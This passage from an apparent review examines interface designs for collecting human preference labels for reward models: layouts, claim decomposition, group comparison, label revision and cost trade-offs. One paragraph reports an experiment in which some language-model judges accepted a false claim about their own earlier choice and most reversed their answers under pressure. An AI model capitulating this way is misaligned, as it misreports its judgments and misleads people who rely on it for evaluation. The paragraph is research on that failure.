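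Surveys offer more direct evidence about lists. A grid puts several questions in the rows of a table with shared answer columns, while an item-by-item format presents each question separately, sometimes on its own page. Čehovin and Vehovar (2023), in *Grid Questions in PC & Smartphone Surveys*, summarise conflicting findings on grids. Some studies found that grids led to more skipped questions, more abandonment and more satisficing, while others found that they saved time and made answers more consistent across items. Greater consistency does not necessarily mean better answers, since it can also result from people giving the same answer in every row.

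The choice also depends on the device. *Comparing Grids With Vertical and Horizontal Item-by-Item Formats for PCs and Smartphones* randomised 1,476 people in Spain in 2016 across seven combinations of device and format. It likewise describes earlier results as mixed. *The Effects of Grids on Web Surveys Completed with Mobile Devices* compared one large grid, two small grids and one item per page on phones and tablets, and found that grids saved time. *An experiment comparing grids* found that the device and splitting the grids both affected the results. It recommends the item-by-item format on both phones and computers so that answers from the two are comparable. A labelling project whose annotators use both phones and computers has the same reason to avoid lists.

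None of these studies tests a list of comparisons against one comparison per screen. The survey results apply best to short material, such as headlines or small images, where several comparisons fit in a table with columns for "A" and "B". An annotator could then straight-line, choosing "A" in every row, as survey respondents do in a grid. If the software randomly decides which response is A, those labels won't bias the data towards one kind of response, but they will still be noise. Long chatbot responses leave little room for a list, so developers will usually show one comparison per screen anyway.

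## How the responses to be compared are laid out

The responses in a single comparison can appear one after the other, side by side or in larger groups, and the software can mark passages in them or break them into short statements. Researchers have tried some of these layouts on real comparisons, so the evidence is more direct than it is for delays or breaks. But the studies are small, and most of them changed other things besides the layout.

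### The work of comparing two long texts

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how people choose between two chatbot responses. They read the conversation and both responses, find the parts that can be compared, form a preference on each difference, and combine these preferences into one choice. They also have to remember one response while reading the other.

Suppose two 200-word responses explain how to get red wine out of a shirt. One recommends cold water in its second sentence, and the other recommends hot water near the end. An annotator can read both in full and still miss the contradiction, because they have forgotten the first recommendation by the time they reach the second. A different layout might help this annotator, but a minimum viewing time would not.

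| Layout | What it is meant to ease | Likely drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One response at a time | Reading | The annotator has to remember the first response while judging the second |
| Side by side | Remembering | The annotator still has to find the matching parts |
| Highlighting | Matching | Unmarked passages may get less attention |
| Single claims | Reading, matching and weighing | Tone and coherence become harder to judge |
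| Groups of responses | No single step, but one judgment produces several labels | There is more to take in at once |

Annotators can also misjudge how much the differences between responses matter. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, a 2023 paper on how annotators score chatbot responses, found that factual errors and inconsistencies had relatively little effect on the overall scores. The researchers suspect that annotators form a first impression of a response, which then influences how they judge each kind of error. If so, a layout that helps annotators find a factual error will not necessarily make them take it into account in their overall score.

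### One at a time or side by side

When annotators see one response at a time, they usually score each one, and the developer infers the preference from the scores. Decision researchers call judging options one at a time separate evaluation, and judging them together joint evaluation.

People can prefer one option when they see the options separately and another when they see them side by side. In a 1996 experiment, the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one of them offered more for the smaller, undamaged dictionary, but people who saw both offered more for the larger one. Hsee's explanation was that anyone can tell a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, so the number has little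 influence until they can compare it with another.

The completeness of a chatbot response is often hard to judge without another response for comparison. Suppose response A describes a medicine in a friendly tone but lists only three of its five common side effects, while response B is curt but lists all five. An annotator who sees only A may not know that anything is missing. Suppose also that A merits 9 out of 10 for tone and 5 for completeness, while B merits 6 and 9. If annotators who see the responses separately give tone a weight of 0.8 and completeness 0.2, A wins by 8.2 to 6.6. If seeing both together leads them to weight the two equally, B wins by 7.5 to 7.0. Annotators may be equally careful in both layouts, so the layout has changed which response wins, not just how accurately people choose it.

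*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that ratings and rankings of the same responses can disagree. People explained their rankings by pointing to differences, for instance that one response was "a bit unnatural", but explained their ratings mostly by saying why each response was good. This fits the theory, but it comes from a handful of examples and does not show that features that are hard to judge alone counted for more when people ranked the responses.

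Side-by-side comparison did better than rubric scoring in *JudgmentBench* (2026), which used outputs deliberately made to differ in quality, so the correct order was known. Annotators who compared two outputs preferred the better one 66.9% of the time. When annotators scored outputs against a rubric, a list of criteria worth points, the better one won only 54.2% of the time. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes and the median rubric 4.73. Over the pooled judgments, the correlation with the true order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics, because a modest advantage on each judgment adds up to a nearly correct ranking. However, the rubric changed the question as well as the display, so the difference may not be due to the display alone. Responses can also be shown separately without a rubric, with annotators giving each a single overall score.

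Scores are also less reliable because people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. Choosing between two items avoids this problem, and it brought annotators' rankings closer to the consensus (correlations of 0.777 to 0.923, compared with 0.714 to 0.870 for scores). But every annotator chose item A more often than item B, in up to 70% of cases. If the software had assigned the positions at random, this would suggest a bias towards whichever item comes first.

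A developer choosing a layout needs to consider more than agreement. Chatbot users normally see one response, so separate evaluation is closer to their experience. They may never be bothered by a slightly unnatural phrase that stands out only beside a smoother one. But if a response about a medicine leaves out a side effect, the omission can harm users whether or not they notice it, and annotators are more likely to catch it when they see responses side by side. The case for joint evaluation is therefore strong for accuracy and completeness but less clear for tone.

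### Highlighting shared words

When responses are shown side by side, annotators still have to look back and forth to find the matching parts. Having them mark the text is one way to make them look closely. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators highlighted passages they liked and disliked in both responses and gave their reasons before choosing between the two. The highlights also record which passages the annotator noticed, which an ordinary preference label does not.

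Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, tested a highlighting tool at Google. Six trained in-house annotators, paid by the day, read web articles and judged five summaries of each. They had used the old interface for six months. The new one was designed to be more readable, and clicking on a word highlighted every occurrence of it in the article and the summaries. The annotators judged summaries of 500 articles with each interface, with three annotators per article.

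Agreement on the best summary fell from an average kappa of 0.59 between pairs of annotators with the old interface to 0.46 with the new one. If the choices were spread evenly over the five summaries, these values would correspond to raw agreement of about 67% and 57%.

The highlighting may not have caused the drop. Annotators picked one summary with the old interface, but with the new one they ranked as many of the best summaries as they liked, which is harder. They were also new to the tool, and kappa recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations. Gooding and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations.

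It was also a weak test of highlighting because the annotators barely used it. They selected 1,836 words in total, little more than one per judgment. With only six annotators, the differences between them are weak evidence about the tool's effect. One annotator never selected any words, and that person's average agreement with the others hardly changed, from 0.44 to 0.46, while everyone else's fell by at least 0.10. But the same person had the lowest agreement to begin with, and the heaviest user had the smallest drop among the other five.

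All six annotators said the feature was useful, including the one who never used it. Gooding and colleagues suggest that annotators may feel they have to praise a tool their employer has built, and they consider the logs more trustworthy. In the logs, how often annotators switched their top choice was significantly related to how much they agreed, so frequent switching could help a developer identify difficult comparisons.

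### Pointing out details in videos

The software can mark what matters so that annotators don't have to. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) built such a system for videos of a robot arm picking up a can and putting it in a bin. They first watched 12 people compare videos with an ordinary side-by-side interface. Some overlooked details such as a small collision with the table. Others could not tell whether the robot's path was long or short because they did not know what was normal.

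The FARPLS interface addressed both problems. Buttons under the videos let annotators jump to key moments and replay them, such as a collision or the robot releasing the can. For each video, a chart showed the feature furthest from the average, measured in standard deviations, and where both videos fell in the range. In Hsee's terms, the chart makes a feature such as path length easier to judge, so annotators may also give it more weight.

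The researchers randomly assigned 21 people to FARPLS and 21 to an ordinary interface. Each person labelled 105 different pairs of videos and 10 repeated pairs.

| | Ordinary interface | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Mean total labelling time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| Mental effort, out of 7 | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Confidence in own labels, out of 7 | 4.81 | 5.29 |

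FARPLS users took 39% longer, about 16 seconds per label instead of 12, and answered about one more of the ten repeated pairs consistently. These differences in time and consistency are statistically significant, while those in effort and confidence are not.

The layout may not be the only reason consistency improved, because FARPLS made two other changes that could also have made people more consistent. It changed the order of the pairs, starting with videos that differed widely so that people could work out their criteria. After each repeated pair, it also praised people who had been consistent and told the others to stay attentive and take a break if they needed one. The ordinary interface gave no such messages.

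The study had no reference answers, so it does not show that the labels were more accurate. If the chart draws attention to path length every time a pair appears, people may choose the shorter path both times even though they care more about collisions. Their labels would then be more consistent but reflect their preferences less accurately. Lyu and colleagues did find that people considered the charts and buttons relevant, and that FARPLS users felt better able to identify important features.

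### Splitting responses into single claims

Shi and colleagues built DxHF, an interface that breaks pairs of chatbot responses into pieces that are easier to match. They drew on 1975 research by J. Scott Armstrong and others, which found that people often judge more accurately when they divide a problem into parts, especially when they are uncertain.

To prepare a comparison, DxHF splits both responses into sentences, and GPT-4o breaks each sentence into claims that each contain one piece of information. For example, one sentence about an actor becomes four claims: he has acting roles, he has written two short films, he has directed two short films, and he is developing his first feature. The prompt is meant to keep GPT-4o to words from the original text, but the model sometimes adds or changes a few.

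A second model then scores how relevant each claim is to the conversation, from 0 to 1. The interface prints less relevant claims in lighter grey. It keeps the claims in their original order unless the annotator clicks a button to sort them by relevance.

Finally, the software links claims with similar meanings across the two responses, and GPT-4o writes a keyword for each link. When the annotator points at a keyword, the software highlights both claims and the passages they came from. The full responses stay at the sides of the screen. The design shows annotators only the ordinary text until they click "decompose", so they can skip the claims when a comparison is easy.

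#### The simulation

Shi and colleagues first tested the idea on simulated annotators. They took 50 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preference labels, and had GPT-4o score either the whole responses or their claims for helpfulness. A simulated annotator then chose response A with probability

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β·s(A)) / (exp(β·s(A)) + exp(β·s(B)))

where s is the score of a response. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the rewards multiplied by β, which sets how reliably the annotator picks the response with the higher score. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at 10 the annotator is close to fully reliable.

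When β was below 2, every version that used claims was more accurate than scoring whole responses. The version that also used relevance and links was the most accurate at every β. The researchers conclude that splitting text into claims helps most when annotators are unreliable.

Part of this result may come from how the claim scores are combined. The paper describes the score of a split response as the average of its claim scores, but its formula sums them. Suppose each response has ten claims, worth 0.6 each in A and 0.5 each in B. The averages differ by 0.1, so with β = 1 the annotator chooses A 52% of the time. The sums differ by 1, so the annotator chooses A 73% of the time. If the simulation used sums, its annotators chose the higher-scoring response more often without judging any better. Summing would not explain why the full version still did best at high β, where even small differences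 in score decide the choice.

#### The study with 160 people

The main experiment recruited 160 native English speakers through Prolific. Each person made five comparisons with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side layout, in an order that varied between people. They said which response was more helpful and rated their certainty from 1 to 5. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the HH-RLHF label.

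Accuracy was 66.3% with DxHF and 61.6% with the ordinary layout (p = 0.029). Comparisons took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF. When the researchers excluded participants with a certainty of 5, the accuracy gain among the remaining 138 was 6.4 percentage points (p = 0.006).

Those 138 people are 86% of the sample, so "less certain" here describes most participants. If the researchers removed all 22 of the others, the two gains imply that these 22 did about six points worse with DxHF. That is only six or seven labels out of 110, so it could easily be chance, but it fits some participants' comments that the extra information was distracting on simple questions. The researchers measured certainty after people had used the interfaces, so the interfaces may have affected it.

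In a smaller study of which features mattered, another 36 people each made three comparisons with the full interface, three without the links, and three without the grey shading. They rated the full version most useful (4.31, compared with 3.94 and 3.81), and the differences between the ratings were significant. Accuracy was 66.7%, 65.7% and about 63%, or about 72, 71 and 68 correct answers out of 108 for each version. These results are far too close to tell whether either feature improves accuracy.

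#### What the gain might mean

The size of the improvement is uncertain because some of the reference labels may be wrong. Gooding and colleagues note that Anthropic found poor average agreement between its own researchers and the crowdworkers whose labels went into such data. If 80% of the reference labels were right, and their errors were independent of the participants' errors, the measured gain of 4.7 points would mean a true gain of 7.8 points.

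The errors may not be independent, though. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimated that 38.97% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. If the same share of the labels in the experiment were wrong, a perfect annotator would match only 61% of them, yet participants matched more than that with both layouts. Either the labels in the experiment were more accurate than that estimate implies, or the participants made some of the same mistakes as the original annotators. If they made the same mistakes, DxHF might have raised the score partly by making those mistakes more common.

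The experiment also used only ten comparisons. Because 160 people judged them, the result is precise for those ten, but it is weak evidence about others. One wrong reference label would affect a tenth of the data, and a large improvement on one or two comparisons could produce most of the average gain.

The result is also limited to certain annotators and texts. Shi and colleagues wanted an interface that would help both careful annotators and those who rush, but they excluded anyone who spent less than ten seconds per response. The study therefore cannot show whether DxHF helps the most hurried annotators, who might never open the claims. They also excluded short responses, questions that require expert knowledge, and pairs that differed in length by more than 30 words. With a larger difference, the longer response would usually have the longer list of claims, which could strengthen a preference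 for longer responses.

It is also unclear whether the improvement came from the claims themselves or from the extra time people spent on the task. A control group that had to look at the ordinary layout for another 18 seconds would help separate these explanations.

The gain, if real, applies mainly to factual content. Shi and colleagues say that DxHF does not suit judgments of tone, style or coherence. A list of claims can make a rambling response look as orderly as a clear one, and it hides whether an apology sounds sincere. One participant warned that people might analyse the claims without reading the text as a whole. A developer could use the list of claims for questions about accuracy and the ordinary layout for questions about style.

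### Letting software decide what stands out

DxHF and FARPLS both guide attention automatically, so a software error can affect every annotator in the same way. For example, if the relevance model gives a low score to a warning about mixing two cleaning products, most annotators will see the warning in pale grey, and many may skip it. Shi and colleagues recognise the risk of bias, so they keep the full text available and the claims in their original order.

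A developer can check for this by withholding the aid from some annotators. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do this in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* to test the automatic scoring system for an AI search tool on the social media platform RedNote. One group of experts sees only the query and the answer. Another group also sees the scoring system's reasoning and the evidence it cites. This extra material can help people notice false statements that sound plausible, but it can also make them trust the system too much. Senior experts review the cases where the groups disagree.

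The aid can also come after the first answer. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators first judge which of two actions by an AI agent handles private information better, and only then see an AI-written list of the information that appears in one response but not the other. The list makes matching easier without influencing the first answer, but it cannot save effort on the first reading.

### Comparing groups

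An annotator can also judge more than two responses at once, as the InstructGPT annotators did when they ranked several responses to each prompt. The labels from one ranking are not independent, because misreading one response can affect every pair that includes it. Shi notes in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) that OpenAI put all the pairs from a prompt into the same training step because the model had tended to overfit when they were treated separately.

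Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let people compare two groups of videos. Their interface arranges short videos of a simulated robot on a circular chart, with similar ones placed together. The annotator selects two groups, removes any videos that do not belong, and says which group is better. Lines on the chart show earlier comparisons and suggest new ones where the reward model is uncertain.

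If one group has five videos and the other has three, the software draws five pairs from them, enough to include every video at least once. When the researchers tried using all 15 possible pairs, the robots often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

Ten people with at least a year's experience in reinforcement learning tried both this interface and ordinary pairwise comparison. They spent 21 minutes with each, giving feedback to teach a one-legged robot to move right. The researchers gave them an explicit rule for judging which movement was better and checked their labels against the known reward.

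| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in equal time | 100 (baseline) | 187 |
| Labels that contradicted the known reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |

For every 100 labels from pairwise comparison (87 correct and 13 wrong), the group interface produced about 187 (167 correct and 20 wrong). The drop in the error rate is less convincing than the rise in output, because one wrong judgment about two groups produces several wrong labels, so there are fewer independent mistakes than wrong labels. The robot trained with the group interface was better in seven of the ten sessions, but the researchers do not claim that the difference in reward is statistically significant.

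More labels also do not provide proportionally more information. In a simulation that limited every method to the same number of labels, robots trained on group comparisons performed significantly worse than robots trained on pairwise comparisons when the software chose the groups. When the simulated annotator chose the groups, the robots performed better than with pairs, but not significantly. However, this annotator chose groups using the true rewards, which a real person can only estimate by watching the videos.

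The participants found the group interface more efficient but harder to use, and Kompatscher and colleagues say it requires well-trained, attentive users. It would probably be even harder to use with text. A person can watch several short clips at once and see that the robot falls over in all of them, but reading eight 200-word responses takes more than six minutes, and readers can miss an important factual difference between similarly worded responses. Grouping is more promising for images, headlines and other outputs that people can take in at a glance.

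## Letting or asking annotators to revise a label

An annotator who has just submitted a label may realise that they pressed the wrong button or missed something in one of the responses. Designers can help annotators correct such mistakes, or avoid them, in several ways:

- A back button lets annotators reopen earlier comparisons whenever they like.
- A review page shows annotators their labels again before the final submission.
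- A prompt to reconsider asks about a particular label, sometimes alongside another person's answer.
- A required reason makes annotators justify their choice, either before they make it or afterwards, with the option of changing their mind.
- Criteria fixed in advance make annotators decide what matters before they see the responses.

A back button helps only annotators who already suspect a mistake. Prompting annotators to review their labels or requiring them to give reasons makes everyone look again, even at correct labels, so it can also introduce errors.

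### What a revision rate measures

In a choice between A and B, changing a wrong label makes it right, and changing a right label makes it wrong. If q is the share of revised labels that were wrong at first, then

change in accuracy = revision rate × (q − (1 − q)) = revision rate × (2q − 1)

When annotators choose between two options and revise 10% of their labels, accuracy rises by four percentage points if 70% of the revisions fall on wrong labels. It does not change if 50% do, and it falls by four points if 30% do. If the first labels are 80% accurate and annotators revise at random, only 20% of revisions fall on wrong labels, so revising 10% of the labels lowers accuracy by six points. Annotators therefore have to spot their own mistakes well enough that most revisions fall on wrong labels, which gets harder as the first labels improve. With more than two options, a revision can also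 replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

The revision rate is especially misleading when a developer compares two interfaces. Suppose 20 of every 100 labels on an ordinary screen are wrong, and annotators notice and correct eight of these, all slips, on a review page. The revision rate is 8% and the final accuracy is 88%. A delay before the first answer might prevent six of the slips. Annotators would then revise only 2% of their labels, and final accuracy would still be 88%. But the delay might also give annotators time for second thoughts and push the revision rate above 8%, with good or bad results depending on q.

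The rate also depends on what the software logs. An annotator who selects A and switches to B before submitting has changed their mind, but the log records a revision only if it stores the first selection. To estimate q, a developer needs both the first and the final label on some comparisons with known answers.

### A second look, with and without help

Shah and Zhou (2016), in *No Oops, You Won't Do It Again*, proposed a two-stage "self-correction" procedure to reduce inadvertent errors in crowd work. Workers first answer a question, then see somebody else's answer and may change their own. A worker paid only for the final answer could click at random in the first stage and copy in the second, so they designed payment rules under which workers earn the most by answering honestly in both stages. Their evidence that the procedure improves labels came from numerical experiments.

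In *An Empirical Study on Short- and Long-Term Effects of Self-Correction*, Kobayashi, Morita and colleagues (2018) tested self-correction on 196 people from a Japanese crowd-work platform, who had to match each photograph of a bird to one of four similar species. Everyone answered 56 questions in two stages, for a flat payment of about $1. In the second stage, half saw only the question and their own first answer. The other half also saw the answer of a worker from the top-scoring fifth of the first group.

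People who saw another worker's answer became more accurate between the two stages (p < 0.001), but people who saw only their own answer did not. The second group may still have changed some answers, with good and bad revisions cancelling out. The task may also have offered few slips to correct. Looking at the same photograph again doesn't help someone who cannot tell the two species apart. Similarly, an annotator who doesn't know whether a drug is safe in pregnancy gains nothing from being asked "Are you sure?"

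The people who saw another worker's answer also did better than the other group on a final test without any help (p < 0.05), so some of them had probably learned to recognise the birds and had not improved only by copying.

Copying would do more damage to preference labels. Two annotators who are each 80% accurate and make independent errors agree on 68% of comparisons. If one of them sees the other's labels and switches to them in half of their disagreements, agreement rises to 84%, but accuracy stays at 80%, because each is right equally often when they disagree. The developer would see higher agreement but have less information. It is also unclear whose answers to show, since a preference comparison may have no correct answer in the way that a bird has a correct species, and annotators who learn to share the taste of a chosen few no longer report their own preferences.

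### Asking for a reason

Annotators can look at an item again without reconsidering their label, but requiring a reason makes them give support for it. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, collected more than 10,000 judgments from MTurk workers about how relevant web pages were to a search topic. In one version of the task, workers only rated the page, and in another they also copied two or three sentences from it to support the rating. Ratings were more accurate in the second version, even though the researchers ignored the copied sentences in this comparison.

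Having to find evidence may make annotators think harder. It may also discourage cheating, because finding a plausible excerpt for a random answer takes about as much work as answering honestly, and somebody might check it. Kutlu and colleagues expected both effects, but their comparison does not separate them. If the improvement comes mainly from deterring cheating, requiring evidence would help much less with a trusted team of annotators on hourly pay.

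Workers who completed at least 20 tasks took an average of 29 seconds when they copied an excerpt and 27 when they didn't. The difference may be small partly because people who found the copying tedious could leave before their twentieth task. Kutlu and colleagues describe earlier research in which an author and two students labeled film reviews, and marking the passages that supported their labels doubled their time.

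Excerpts also let someone else revise a rating. In a third version of the task, a second worker checked each rating against the excerpt and kept or changed it. On a comparison screen, this would work well if the deciding evidence were a sentence that gives the wrong dosage, for example, but badly for omissions, because when a response leaves out a warning, the annotator has no sentence to copy.

In a study reported in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026), 20 people chose which screen they preferred in each of the same 600 pairs of AI-generated mobile app screens. Thirteen of them returned to judge the 106 pairs on which the group had split 10–10 or 11–9. For each pair, they saw their earlier choice, wrote a brief reason and could change the choice. They changed about 100 of 1,378 choices (7.3%).

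The rate was this low even though the pairs were contested and people spent two to three minutes on each, compared with 15 to 24 seconds the first time. One possible explanation is that people disagreed with each other but were each quite sure of their own preference. Someone who always prefers dark screens has no reason to change their mind just because others prefer light ones. The written reasons fit this explanation. Peng and colleagues scored how far each person stressed readability over visual polish, and the scores from one half of the material correlated strongly with those from the other half (r = 0.92).

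The procedure may also have discouraged revision, because asking people to explain a choice they can see on the screen invites them to defend it. A control group that judged the pairs again without seeing its earlier choices would show how much this mattered. Matters of taste have no reference answer, so there is no way to calculate q, and without q the revision rate cannot show whether the labels improved.

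### Errors that annotators do not notice

Psychologists call it "choice blindness" when people don't notice that an outcome differs from what they chose. In a 2005 experiment, people chose between photographs of two faces. The researchers secretly swapped some of the choices, and participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time. Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with preference labels in *Aligning to Illusions*.

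Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from HH-RLHF, shown side by side, and selected the better response in each pair. After each of ten comparisons, they saw a new page with a single response under a heading that identified it as their selection, and were asked to justify the choice. On four of these pages, the response was the one they had rejected. The page did not show the other response or indicate whether the displayed one was A or B.

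Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the "morning star", then praised the response they had rejected for being "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

The 91% of swaps that drew no objection fooled people in different ways. Wu had language models sort the justifications by content, then checked the results by hand.

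| Content of the justification | Share of swapped trials |
|---|---|
| Says that the displayed response was not the one chosen | 9.0% |
| Matches the response the participant had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Matches the displayed response | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match to either | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the justifications clearly adopted the rejected response. In a third of cases, people apparently wrote from memory of their real choice, perhaps without reading the page. Some may also have noticed the swaps and kept quiet, since nine people who never objected during the task described them in a questionnaire afterwards.

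Why annotators stayed silent matters little to a developer who relies on revision, because a wrong label stays wrong unless the annotator changes it. The swapped page looks much like what an annotator would see after a misclick, since both show, as the annotator's choice, a response they did not mean to choose. If five labels in every 100 are misclicks and annotators catch 9% of them on a review page, about one label in 220 gets corrected. Annotators might catch many more if the page showed both responses and outlined the chosen one, or if it asked them to check for mistakes. Wu acknowledges that professional platforms often keep both responses on the screen.

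Revision can fix only the errors that annotators notice and choose to report. An annotator who always assumes the longer response is more thorough, for example, will confirm that judgment at every review because it still seems right to them.

Wu also tested 15 language models, since developers sometimes use models as judges in place of people. Wu had each model compare 200 pairs of responses, then calmly told it that it had preferred the response it had actually rejected. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. Some models caught the error with the help of their own written reasoning, which stayed in the conversation. When the first answer was only a label, four models accepted the claim significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When the experimenter openly pressed the models to reconsider and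 argued for the other response, the median model changed its answer in 91.4% of cases.

These results concern software rather than people, but they suggest trying a review page that shows annotators their own earlier reason next to their choice, and a prompt to reconsider that doesn't hint at an answer.

### What unrepaired errors do to a reward model

To test the effect of leaving wrong labels in the data, Wu randomly reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models of two sizes on them. The average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses in a test set halved when 16.3% of the labels were reversed for the smaller model (86 million parameters) and 32.6% for the larger one (2 billion). Accuracy in predicting the preferred response showed little of this effect. For the smaller model, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by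 4.5 points with 30%.

Wu then used the smaller reward models, trained on partly reversed labels, to choose the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt, and scored the chosen responses with a reward model trained on the unaltered labels. Choosing this way improved the responses less as the share of reversed labels grew, and not at all at 50%. But the scores each smaller model gave its chosen responses still rose with the number of candidates, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

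Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest reward gaps removed nearly all of the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Wu argues that this is alarming because annotators are most likely to be unsure about close comparisons. But the experiment reversed every label in the close group, and an annotator who guesses is wrong only half the time.

The 91% figure from the first half of the study measures how often participants failed to report changes the experimenter had made, not how often they chose the wrong label. Ordinary labelling software stores what the annotator clicked, so combining the results of the two halves does not give an estimate of real damage.

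### When there may be no preference to correct

Revising a label assumes the annotator has a better answer to give. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels express no settled preference. They build on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that people often gave unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart.

Some of their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, and it is hard to imagine a preference that would explain this. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the reply seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Both views are reasonable, so changing either score to match the other would make the scores more consistent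 but not more accurate.

They report that excluding the more inconsistent annotators from the PluriHarms harm ratings changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. To get the verdicts, they repeatedly drew five annotators and counted ratings above 50 out of 100 as "harmful".

The 18.6% figure is less reliable than it appears because it may combine two counts. The paper's appendix reports 17 changed verdicts when only the more consistent half of annotators voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did. Seventeen is 18.6% of about 91 prompts, while the total of 28 is 18.6% of about 150. Excluding a random half of the annotators would also change some verdicts near the dividing line.

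The measure of inconsistency raises a further doubt. For each annotator and each theme, such as self-harm, it is

inconsistency = variance of the ratings within the theme / variance expected for as many prompts drawn at random from that annotator's ratings

This formula doesn't compare two ratings of the same prompt. An annotator who separates mild prompts about self-harm from severe ones will score as more inconsistent than one who rates them all about the same, so some of what the paper counts as inconsistency may be good judgment.

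Ghafouri and colleagues consider the strongest reply to be that better statistical models can account for the problem, for instance by estimating each annotator's reliability and each comparison's ambiguity. Such models work well when annotators are purely guessing. If a share u of annotators have no preference and choose at random, the effect is the same as flipping a share u/2 of the labels at random, which shrinks the reward gap but never reverses it.

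Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the inconsistency they found leans towards more lenient harm ratings, but this depends on the doubtful measure above. They argue more convincingly that researchers should throw out an empty response but ask a better question when a judgment shifts with the wording. With one label per comparison, researchers can't use any statistical model to determine whether a particular annotator was guessing or torn.

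They also concede that comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably rest on stable preferences, and that nobody has yet shown that filtering out inconsistent annotators improves reward models. Their evidence comes from scores and harm ratings rather than choices between two responses.

To find unsettled preferences, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend hidden repeats, in which the same item returns after at least 20 others. Repeats avoid the weakness of the app-screen study because annotators do not see their earlier answer. But the recommended 15 to 20 repeats per annotator give only a rough estimate of consistency. For someone who is consistent 80% of the time, 20 repeats leave a standard error of about nine percentage points, which is precise enough to identify an annotator who guesses but not to rank the others. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest an "unsure" button for annotators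 who have no preference.

### Deciding what matters first

If annotators build their preferences while they read, a designer can try to have them decide some of what matters beforehand. Wu recommends asking annotators to state their criteria before they choose. An annotator who has written "must list the side effects" before seeing two responses about a medicine will find it harder to choose the friendlier one and decide afterwards that tone was what mattered.

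*CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) uses criteria drafted in advance to score responses to hospital cases. A language model that knows what later happened to the patient drafts a list of criteria for each case, without seeing the responses under evaluation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a response's score is the points it collects divided by the total of the positive points, with a minimum of zero. For example, a list might give 8 points for adjusting a dose to the patient's kidney function, 4 for saying when to repeat a blood test, and −6 for suggesting an unsafe drug. A response that adjusts the dose but suggests the unsafe drug would score (8 − 6)/12, or about 0.17. Physicians also edited such lists, graded responses against them and gave separate blinded preferences between pairs of responses. The project does not provide evidence that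 drafting criteria in advance improves preference labels.

Asking annotators to judge responses against criteria written in advance may have mixed results. In *JudgmentBench*, people who scored outputs against a rubric identified the better one less often than people who compared the two directly. A list written in advance also cannot cover faults that nobody foresaw, such as a response inventing a source. The software could let annotators add a criterion after reading, provided it records that the criterion was added late. The developer could then check whether late additions mostly describe real faults or mostly favour the response that was already ahead.

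## What extra accuracy costs, and how to test several design choices at once

Most designs that might make annotators more careful also slow them down. A developer could instead use the extra time to collect more labels with the ordinary interface, so a slower design is worth adopting only if it improves the data more than those labels would.

### A slower layout or two more annotators

In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, accuracy was 61.6% with an ordinary side-by-side layout and 66.3% with DxHF, which took 18 seconds longer. A developer could instead keep the ordinary layout, ask three annotators about each comparison and take the majority answer. If each annotator is right with probability a and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

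majority accuracy = a³ + 3a²(1 − a)

With a = 0.616, the vote is 67.1% accurate, slightly better than DxHF. If an ordinary comparison takes t seconds, the vote takes 3t seconds and DxHF takes t + 18, so DxHF is faster whenever t is more than nine.

Comparisons of chatbot responses nearly always take longer than that. The trained annotators who worked on *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward-model project, took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair. For a comparison that takes a minute, DxHF takes 78 seconds and the vote takes 180. At $15 an hour, DxHF costs about 33 cents and the vote costs 75. But Christiano's contractors judged short video clips in three to five seconds. At four seconds per label, three labels take 12 seconds, while a single label takes 22 if the interface adds 18 seconds.

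A majority vote needs a third annotator only when the first two disagree. At 61.6% accuracy, they disagree 47% of the time, so asking the third only in those cases takes an average of 2.47 labels per comparison and gives the same result as always asking three. This raises the break-even point from 9 seconds to about 12.

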